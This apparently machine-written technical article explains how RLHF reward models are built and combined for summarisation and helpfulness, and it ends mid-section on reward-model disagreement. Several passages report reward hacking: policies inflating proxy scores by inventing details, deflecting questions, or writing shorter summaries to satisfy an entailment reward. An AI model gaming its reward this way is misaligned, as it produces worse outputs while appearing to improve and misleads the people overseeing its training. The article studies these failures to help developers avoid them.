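# Combining reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, for summarisation and helpfulness

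## How human preferences become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to predict human judgement. The language model being trained is called the policy, which in reinforcement learning means whatever assigns probabilities to the available actions. Here, the actions are all the possible responses to a prompt. Developers use RLHF where people can recognise quality more easily than they can define it, as with a good summary or a helpful answer.

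Developers often train a policy against several reward models. One may score how much of the needed information a summary contains, and another may score whether the source supports the summary's statements. These scores can conflict, so the rule for combining them affects what the policy learns. Every such rule builds on the procedure for a single reward model.

### Learning to summarise from comparisons

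Developers usually adapt a language model to a task by supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate human-written examples. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) objected that this objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym. They trained a summariser on readers' preferences instead.

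The researchers took their material from Reddit, where people often attach a short "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") to a long post. From about 3 million posts they kept 123,169 with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), a narrow range that limits the effect of length on people's judgements. More than half of the posts came from one forum about relationships. For each post the researchers drew summaries from several sources, including the current policy and the original poster, and showed them in pairs to paid labellers. A labeller first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean without seeing the post, and then chose the better one. The published data contain 64,832 of these comparisons.

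A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. These records are noisy. Labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time in the training data, and even the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time on a subset of the comparisons.

The reward model began as a copy of the fine-tuned summariser with a new output layer that returns a number. Training raised the score of the chosen summary relative to that of the rejected one. The policy started as the supervised fine-tuned model, and the researchers trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps each update small. The policy wrote a summary, the reward model scored the finished text, and the update made high-scoring summaries more probable.

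Labellers preferred summaries from a trained policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The policy with 6.7 billion parameters did better still. Its summaries were longer than the human ones, but its preference rate was still about 65% after a statistical correction for length.

In a separate exercise labellers rated summaries from 1 to 7 on four axes:

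- **Coverage**: how much of the important information in the post the summary contains. Other papers call this completeness.
- **Accuracy**: whether the post contains what the summary states. Other papers call this factuality or faithfulness. Any unsupported statement, however small, capped the rating at 5.
- **Coherence**: how easily the summary reads on its own.
- **Overall quality**: how well the summary represents the post, all things considered.

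The policies trained with human feedback scored higher than the supervised ones on every axis, and coverage improved most. Across models, coverage correlated closely with overall quality, while coherence was uniformly high and had little room to improve. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy received a perfect overall rating 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries.

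The preference pairs had no separate label for completeness, so the emphasis on it came from the labellers' overall choices. One comparison, which the researchers picked for its difficulty, illustrates how. A woman had written to a wedding forum that she dreaded shopping for a dress without her mother and could hardly get her bridal party together. One summary mentioned both worries but claimed that she doubted whether to try on dresses at all, which she had not said. The other was accurate but covered only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the fuller summary and three chose the accurate one. Most pairs in the training data had a single labeller, so the reward model would learn from one vote in a case like this, and nothing in the data would show that completeness and accuracy had conflicted.

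For dialogue, the usual counterpart to the Reddit data is Anthropic's helpfulness data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with language models, most of them with 52 billion parameters, and ask for help with questions, documents or plans. At each turn the worker saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one. Workers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" meant. Each item consists of a prompt, two responses and a crowdworker's label (*Constitutional AI*, 2022), the same form as in the Reddit data. Bai and colleagues also collected a separate set for harmlessness, in which workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful response.

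### From choices to scores

The step from a choice to a number relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, and that the difference between two scores fixes how often people prefer one response to the other. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$,

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

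When two responses have equal scores, people prefer each one 50% of the time. When the scores differ by 1, people prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. This rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3. Each further point multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.7.

Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the person's actual choice. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher than the other and 2.13 when it scores two points lower, so confident mistakes dominate the updates.

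The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding a quantity $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to the score of every response to that prompt therefore leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The difference becomes $(r(x,y_1) + c(x)) - (r(x,y_2) + c(x))$, and $c(x)$ cancels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state this as a lemma in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say in statistical terms that preference pairs identify only differences in reward.

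Raw scores from two reward models are not comparable, even when both models predict preferences well. Suppose a completeness model gives a summary 4 and a factuality model gives it 1. The summary is not necessarily more complete than it is factual, because the factuality model would fit its training data equally well if it added 5 to every score for that post, which would raise the summary's score to 6. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. This is a sensible convention, but it only sets one average over the whole dataset, not the offset for each prompt.

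### Training against the score

A policy that simply maximised its score could drift towards text unlike anything the reward model had seen in training. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from the starting policy. With $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_0$ for the starting policy, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

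The first term is the expected reward. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the starting policy. It is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the starting policy seldom wrote. A larger weight β means a smaller change. Stiennon and colleagues write that this penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response and keeps its output close to the reward model's training data.

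The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_0(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each response's new probability is the probability the starting policy gave it, multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and divided by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities again sum to one. $Z(x)$ cancels in the odds between any two responses, so if one response's reward is one point higher, its odds against the other are multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 0.5.

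The trained policy depends on the starting policy's probabilities as well as on the scores. Suppose the starting policy writes a complete summary of a post 10% of the time and a patchy one 90% of the time, and the complete summary scores one point higher. At β = 1, the odds go from 1:9 to 2.7:9, which raises the complete summary's probability to 23%. At β = 0.5 it rises to 45%, and at β = 0.25 to 86%. A response that the starting policy would never write keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score.

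Rafailov and colleagues' second lemma follows from the same formula. Adding to the reward a constant that depends only on the prompt multiplies every term by the same factor, and dividing by $Z(x)$ removes that factor. The undetermined constant is harmless with one reward model, but it matters when a rule compares two models' scores, for instance by keeping the lower one.

Computing $Z(x)$ is impractical because it requires a sum over every possible text. PPO approaches the solution by sampling. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. This allows DPO to fit the policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model.

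Best-of-*n* sampling also uses a reward model, but without training the policy. The starting policy generates *n* responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of this procedure is usually given as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.2 for *n* = 8 and 5.2 for *n* = 512. Stiennon and colleagues' two main PPO policies ended at 18 and 14. Yet when they compared best-of-*n* with PPO at the same average reward, labellers judged the summaries similar in quality. A given KL divergence therefore means different things for different methods, so it is most useful for comparing runs of the same method.

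### Over-optimisation

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, and some of its scores are wrong. A policy is reward hacking when it gains reward by exploiting those errors rather than by giving better responses. Over-optimisation occurs when training goes so far that true quality falls while the score still rises. Stiennon and colleagues observed this when they trained policies against an earlier reward model at a range of values of β and had labellers compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but with further training the predicted quality kept rising while labellers' actual preference fell, until the scores were negatively correlated with what people preferred.

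Measuring this carefully with people is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n*, and checked the results against the gold model.

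The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed, flattened and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers fitted the gain in gold score with two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $a$ controls the early rise and $b$ the later fall, and both take different values for the two methods. For best-of-*n*, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and is gone at $e$ times that distance, so the decline is more gradual. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

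Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, and therefore a higher peak. More preference data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies predicted choices hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Unexpectedly, the KL penalty acted like stopping the training early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not change the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

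They offer two explanations for the shape of the curve. The first is that if the proxy's score is the true score plus random noise, choosing responses with high scores partly selects for favourable noise. Under simple assumptions about the noise, this shrinks the gain but cannot turn it into a loss. They therefore attribute the fall mainly to the second explanation, which is that optimisation produces responses outside the range of the reward model's training. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, and a proxy that had learned this pattern would keep rewarding length after it stopped helping. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the mechanism more generally, noting that optimisation changes the responses and therefore the region in which the reward model has to extrapolate.

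These results come from older models in the GPT-3 family, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a gold model cannot reveal the errors human labellers make about what they want. The basic pattern has held up since. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score and found that the same reinforcement-learning formula fits DPO and related methods, which train no separate reward model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the rise and fall as consistent across training methods and model sizes. It also cites evidence that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less.

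Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They model the quality of responses as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that a policy with KL divergence at most $K$, informed by $M$ comparisons, can gain no more than

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

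where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the limit. Moving further from the starting policy stops paying once the data run out, and the data run out slowly: by their rule, ten times as many comparisons justify a KL budget only about 2.3 larger.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the results depend on data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were free of noise. Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact form. $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse throughout. The experiment used best-of-*n* and a reweighting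 of sampled responses, and they leave tests with human preferences and policy training to later work.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) examined what policies learn when their proxy score rises faster than their quality, using three families of language models and proxy reward models matched for accuracy. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in the gold score, which levelled off. By the definitions above, this is reward hacking without the final decline. The policies' faults depended on which proxy they were trained against, though the two proxies could not be told apart by their accuracy. One rewarded confident specifics, and policies trained against it invented details about nonexistent things in 97% to 100% of test questions. The other rewarded displays of diligence, and its policies deflected factual questions in 67% to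 98% of cases.

### Why use more than one reward model

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) lists two remedies that recur in the literature on over-optimisation: finer-grained reward models, which make the training signal more informative, and ensembles, which make it more robust.

A developer may want several qualities, such as completeness and factuality. When a single reward model is trained on overall preference, the labellers' choices fix the trade-off between these qualities, and nobody can adjust it afterwards. Some qualities also conflict so strongly that a reward model for one is useless for the other. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance on the opposite data. Training on a mixture of the two sets worked for them. The alternative to a single reward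 model is to keep one per quality and combine the scores, most simply in a weighted sum.

A developer may also want to measure a single quality but not trust any one reward model to judge it. An ensemble combines several reward models trained to judge the same quality. The two proxies of Wang and colleagues were equally accurate, but training on them produced different faults, so each could expose some of the other's errors. An ensemble can't catch errors that all its members miss, and neither of those proxies checked facts. Disagreement between a completeness model and a factuality model may reflect a real trade-off in the response, whereas disagreement between two factuality models means that at least one is wrong.

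## Deciding what each reward model should judge

A developer who wants summaries to be both complete and factual can ask labellers which of two summaries is better overall, and train one reward model on their answers. Or they can ask about completeness and factuality separately, and train a reward model for each. The developer needs to decide this before choosing a rule for combining scores, because a conflict between the two qualities is visible only if each has its own score.

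### One overall judgement or several

An overall judgement reflects everything the labeller cares about, including qualities missing from the instructions. It also lets the labeller weigh those qualities case by case, since a small factual error may matter little in a summary of a film plot but a great deal in a summary of a dosage guideline. But a preference pair doesn't record the reason for the choice. If the policy starts inventing details, the developer can't tell from the score whether the reward model misjudges facts or has learned that labellers tolerate errors in fuller summaries.

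Separate judgements are more concrete. A labeller can check whether a source supports a statement without deciding how much the answer matters, and a developer can test a factuality model on known errors. But someone must then decide how much added completeness justifies a given loss of factuality, a trade-off that labellers otherwise make implicitly. Each quality also needs a definition. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that even a popular concept like "hallucination rate" means different things in different papers.

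Bai and colleagues found that a single reward model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data could favour helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. Larger reward models did better on both kinds of data and depended less on the proportions of the mixture. Policies trained on the mixture were very helpful, and much less harmful than policies trained on helpfulness alone. However, too much weight on avoiding harm produces safe responses that do not address what the person needs, and too much weight on helpfulness produces help with harmful plans.

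The two datasets differed in how their conversations developed, as well as in the question workers answered. Helpfulness conversations improved as they went on, but harmlessness conversations deteriorated because workers chose the worse response at each turn. Bai and colleagues used this method to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but concede it is probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

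Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, measured how much mixing worsens a reward model's judgments. They trained three reward models on Bai and colleagues' data and tested them on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. Each pair contained one safe response and one harmful one.

| Training data | Prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful response to a harmless prompt |
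|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A harmful answer to a jailbreak is usually more "helpful" than a refusal, so the goals of helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on these prompts. The reward model trained on both lost about four points of accuracy on helpfulness and still scored the harmful response higher a quarter of the time. These figures are for reward models and do not measure how often a trained chatbot would comply.

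### Ways to judge a single quality

The most direct method is to have labellers compare each pair of responses on a single quality, such as factuality or safety, and train a reward model on their choices as usual. Meta trained separate helpfulness and safety models for Llama 2 this way. Each quality needs its own set of labels.

An existing classifier can avoid that cost. Textual entailment is the task of deciding whether one text supports another, and public datasets for it are plentiful. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used an entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters as a factuality reward. The classifier takes the source document $s$ and the finished summary $y$, and the reward is

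$$r(s,y) = \log P(\text{entailed} \mid s, y)$$

The reward is 0 when the classifier gives a 100% probability that the source supports the summary, −0.7 at 50%, and −4.6 at 1%. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this reward has the same zero point for every document.

A policy could satisfy this reward by copying a sentence or by saying very little, so Roit and colleagues also penalised the policy for diverging from the supervised summariser. They tried two penalty strengths, equivalent to β of about 0.11 and 0.25. Their main test used 200,000 BBC news articles, with each article's opening sentence as the reference summary. Those sentences often contain information missing from the rest of the article, so a model that imitates them learns to add unsupported details.

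With the lighter penalty, the classifier accepted 95% of the policy's summaries, compared with 64% for the supervised model. Three human raters then assessed each of 100 summaries per system. They found the policy's summaries fully supported in 57% of their judgements, compared with 27% for the supervised model and 24% for the BBC's own sentences. They also rated the policy's summaries more salient and more concise.

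The gap between 95% and 57% shows how much the classifier missed. Of 39 summaries that most raters rejected, 28 had a small addition such as a name, a number or a job title. The classifier had accepted most of these 28, and reinforcement learning cannot remove errors that the reward does not detect. One summary correctly called a man an ambassador, although the article never mentioned his post. Roit and colleagues suspect that in such cases the classifier relied on facts from its own training.

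The policy also became more factual partly by leaving things out. Average summary length fell from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens. Roit and colleagues examined 60 edits that changed the classifier's prediction during training with the heavier penalty, and 27 dropped a detail. Another 13 replaced a specific claim with a broader one, so that astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". A much smaller policy, with 220 million parameters, hacked the reward by writing summaries half as long as the references. The raters' salience judgments suggest that the larger policy dropped little of importance, but a one-sentence summary can't include much anyway.

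On the Reddit posts, Roit and colleagues compared their policy's summaries with those that Stiennon and colleagues had published from a policy trained on overall preferences. The classifier classified 99.4% of the entailment-trained summaries as entailed by the post, compared with 94.6% of Stiennon and colleagues' summaries and 94.1% of those from Roit and colleagues' own supervised model. The entailment-trained summaries also scored highest on a separate measure based on question answering, which matters because the classifier had supplied the training reward. The summaries trained on overall preferences were longer, at 37 tokens compared with 27. People did not compare the two sets, so we don't know whether readers would prefer the more factual summaries to the longer ones.

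A single network can also return several scores. *HelpSteer2* (2024) is an open dataset for training such models. It has 10,679 prompts with two responses each, and people rated every response on five attributes using five-point scales, as *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes. Because each response has its own ratings, a reward model can learn by regression to match them as closely as possible. One of the scales combines correctness with completeness. A response earns the top rating of 4 only if it omits no necessary detail and contains nothing false, and a rating of 2 can reflect missing details, minor hallucinations or both. A developer therefore cannot tell from a model's score on that scale whether a response is incomplete or incorrect.

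*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 outputs, including honesty, verbosity and safety. ArmoRM adds a linear layer to a frozen Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters, so each output is a weighted sum of the same internal features. Fitting that layer needs only a standard regression on a CPU. A gating network then sets the weights on the outputs according to the prompt. ArmoRM with the gating network scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better response. Its scores in the main categories ranged from 76.8 on difficult chat to 97.3 on reasoning.

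The shared features reduce the compute ArmoRM needs, but they let one fault in the frozen network distort many of the 19 scores at once. ArmoRM's scale is also very different from that of other reward models. The library paper *reward-lens* (2026) reports average score differences within preference pairs of 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM and 4 to 10 for Skywork, a single-score model of similar size. If a developer added the two models' scores without rescaling them, ArmoRM would have almost no influence.

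The last option, which needs no training, is to give a general language model a rubric (a written list of criteria) and ask for a verdict. For harmlessness, *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses a prompt that contains the conversation, the response, and a yes-or-no question about whether the response is offensive or discriminatory, helps with a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice without care. A developer can turn such a verdict into a graded score by taking the probability of the answer, as Roit and colleagues did with their classifier.

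Gehrmann compared prompted language models with a purpose-built judge on 7,793 summaries in several languages, which people had marked as supported or unsupported by the source. He gave the language models the same instructions as the human raters. Their verdicts correlated with the raters' at 0.42 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 for the purpose-built judge, which had the advantage of being trained on ratings from the same dataset. The prompted models did better than a general entailment classifier. The strongest language models in the test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so the gap may have changed.

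Those two agreed with each other 89% of the time, more often than the human raters did, which suggests they rely on similar cues. Gehrmann also cites evidence that adding detail to a judge's instructions barely changes its performance, so a developer who rewrites a rubric cannot assume the judgements have changed to match.

### What each judge receives as input

A reward model can only assess support for a claim if its input includes the source, and even then it may use the source poorly. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave four language-model judges a question, a source text and two answers. With sources under 1,000 tokens, the best judge was almost always right on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, every judge's accuracy fell below 50%. Tang and colleagues attribute this to training that focuses on qualities of the response itself, such as helpfulness and safety.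 Some failures were formatting errors, where the judge gave no usable verdict.

Faithfulness to the source was added as an explicit criterion, and several judges were retrained. The accuracy of one judge with 7 billion parameters rose from 43% to 65.5% on pairs of summaries. However, the benchmark determines the correct answers for summaries using ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference text. Such measures are poor at detecting unsupported claims, so the gain is weaker evidence about factuality than about using long inputs.

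Developers sometimes have a reward model score only part of the output. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reasoning model, which writes out its working before a final summary for the user. DeepSeek's helpfulness model scored only the summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. Its safety model scored the whole response, because harmful content could also appear in the working.

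The two models also learned from different kinds of data. For helpfulness, DeepSeek used 66,000 preference pairs judged by an earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3. It had each pair judged four times with the responses in random order, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses. For safety, it used 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, so the model learned to score each response individually.

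DeepSeek writes the reward for the last stage of training as a sum of three terms, for reasoning, general queries and language. Each general query belongs to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only that set's reward model scores the response. DeepSeek therefore never had to decide how much extra helpfulness would make up for a given loss of safety within one response. The balance between the two depends on the mix of prompts. A weakness of this arrangement is that the policy loses no helpfulness reward when it unnecessarily refuses a prompt in the safety set.

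DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for maths, coding and logic problems. A program compared the final answer with the known one or ran the code against test cases, and another rule checked the format. DeepSeek used no learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies hack such models in large-scale training. Another rule rewarded the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. The learned preference rewards ran only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them risked reward hacking. According to Gehrmann, Google also used rubric-based scoring alongside learned reward models for Gemini 2.5.

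### When people disagree

Scores can also conflict because people disagree. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed on the better summary 72% of the time. In Gehrmann's test data, raters agreed 73% of the time on whether the source supported a summary. Roit and colleagues' three raters were unanimous on that question for 60% of summaries. When three raters split two to one, one of the three pairs still agrees, so 60% unanimity corresponds to 73% agreement between pairs of raters. Raters therefore agreed about as often on the narrow question of factuality as on the broad question of which summary was better, though the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

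Labelling mistakes and real differences in preference can produce the same agreement rate. Suppose that for every pair of responses, 84% of labellers choose the same one. Two labellers drawn at random then agree $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 = 73\%$ of the time. Everyone might want the same thing and make mistakes 16% of the time, or 16% of labellers might consistently want something else. Collecting more labels and taking the majority choice averages out the mistakes, but it also discards the minority's preference.

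Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a labeller's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to each of the 80% of users with high incomes, who find it a minor nuisance, and 10 to each of the others. Mentioning the grant then has an average value of $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so a Bradley-Terry model scores the response that mentions the grant about 1.4 points lower, and the policy learns not to mention it.

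They prove that, with comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count:

$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y'} P(y \text{ preferred to } y')$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible responses. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all alternatives. It mostly reflects how many people prefer the response, rather than how strongly they prefer it. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, ranking by Borda count matches ranking by average value. In general, no method can recover average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Regression on numerical ratings recovers the average rating, which is an argument for data like HelpSteer2's if raters use the scale in the same way.

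Siththaranjan and colleagues also offer a way to detect the problem. Their reward model returns a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each response, and predicts

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread means that people's valuations of the response vary for reasons outside the input. The statistic $r^2$ gives the share of all variation in value that the response itself explains. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two together, even though nobody had told the model that the labels answered two different questions. A second version of the method gave lower values in the same order, so the drop after merging is more informative than any fixed threshold.

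Using the spread can also make a single model more cautious. Ranking responses by the second version's 1st percentile instead of its mean scored the harmful response higher on 13% of jailbreaks, compared with 25% for the ordinary mixed model. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68%. The model trained only on harmlessness data still did far better on jailbreaks.

Using separate reward models for different groups of people requires a record of which group supplied each label and a rule for using the scores. If the chatbot is told that a student has a low income, the developer can use that group's reward model or add income to the input of one shared model. Otherwise, someone must decide how much weight to give each group's scores. Separate models make that decision explicit, but each is trained on fewer labels.

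### Choosing an arrangement

A developer can settle these choices in the following order:

1. List the qualities whose balance may need to change later, or whose failures need separate checks. If there are none, train one reward model on overall preferences.
2. Use a rule wherever a program can settle the matter, as with a known answer or a required format.
3. For each remaining quality, train a dedicated model if labels for that quality exist. Otherwise, try an existing classifier or a prompted judge, and compare its verdicts with people's on a sample of the policy's own responses.
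4. Choose the input for each judge. Include the source for factuality, and the whole output for harm.
5. Record the question behind every label and, where possible, the rater's group. Collect repeated labels on a sample. If $r^2$ drops sharply when two sets of labels are merged, keep them apart.
6. Train a model for each group only if the system will know which group it is serving, or if someone will take responsibility for the weights.

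## Why reward models trained on the same preferences disagree

Even when the quality to measure and the preference labels are fixed, training can produce many different reward models. Training starts from a pretrained language model and involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in such choices can produce reward models that predict people's preferences equally well but favour different responses. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google, 2023) measured how large these differences are, how they affect the policy, and how much averaging several reward models helps.

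### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, an older family of Google language models, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of web text each copy read. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. Some pairs shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning, while others came from different pretraining runs.

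Two of the three tasks used existing preference pairs, from Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries and Bai and colleagues' helpfulness dialogues. The third was factual summarisation of BBC news articles, following Roit and colleagues. For that task, the reward models learned from public entailment labels on single texts rather than from preferences.

The 25 models for each task were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At 3 billion parameters, they correctly predicted 71.4% of the Reddit preferences on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The figures were 69.2% and 0.6 points for helpfulness, and 91.3% and 0.5 points for entailment. Accuracy would therefore give a developer little reason to choose one model over another.

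Equal accuracy does not mean equal predictions, however. A model that is right on 71.4% of pairs is wrong on 28.6%, and if two such models were wrong on different pairs, they would disagree on 57% of them. To see how often the models disagreed in use, Eisenstein and colleagues had the starting policy write several summaries of each post and checked whether two reward models gave the same summary the highest score. The results for the 3-billion-parameter models were:

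| Summaries per post | Same top pick by chance | Same top pick, different pretraining | Same top pick, same pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 78% | 86% |
| 4 | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| 16 | 6% | 40% | 57% |
| 64 | 2% | 26% | 43% |

Reward models from different pretraining runs picked different best responses out of 16 for 55% to 61% of prompts, across all three model sizes and both preference tasks. Larger models were no more consistent, and when two models shared their pretraining, their agreement on the best of 16 summaries fell with size, from 70% to 65% to 57%.

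If several of the 16 summaries are equally good, two models can choose different ones and both be right, so how highly one model scores another's choice is more informative than whether their choices match. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices 2.21 points higher on average than a single random summary. Models with the same pretraining scored those choices 1.96 points higher, and models with different pretraining scored them 1.68 points higher. About a quarter of the apparent improvement therefore disappeared when a reward model with a different pretraining seed scored the choices.

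### Underspecification

In machine learning, a training procedure is called underspecified if it gives reliable results on data like its training data but variable results on other data. Preference pairs constrain a reward model's scores for responses similar to those in the pairs. Many scoring functions satisfy these constraints but can give very different scores to other responses.

Suppose the completeness and length of summaries always rise together in the training pairs. One reward model might learn to score completeness, another length, and a third the average of the two, and all three would make the same predictions on those pairs. The policy then writes a padded summary that is no more complete than an ordinary one but scores three points higher on length. The completeness model gives it no advantage. The length model predicts that people will prefer it 95% of the time and the averaging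 model predicts 82%, and the preference data can't show which of the three models is right.

Pretraining influences which of these functions a reward model learns. Fine-tuning starts with the features the language model already uses to represent text, and some features make a good fit easier to reach than others. Two reward models built on the same pretrained copy start with the same features, so they tend to judge unfamiliar responses in similar ways. This is consistent with the higher agreement between models that shared their pretraining, and it makes their agreement weaker evidence that a response is good. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that such models overestimate the quality of one another's top picks.

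### How training widens the disagreement

Best-of-*n* only selects among responses that the starting policy already writes. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so it can move much further from the responses in the preference data. To follow the effect on the Reddit task, Eisenstein and colleagues paused every 2,000 training steps and sampled five summaries per post from the policy. They then compared how pairs of reward models ranked the five, using Spearman's rank correlation:

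$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses and $d_i$ is the difference between the two models' ranks for response $i$. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones, and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose one model ranks five summaries 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is $1 - 24/120 = 0.8$, which is high even though the models rank different summaries first.

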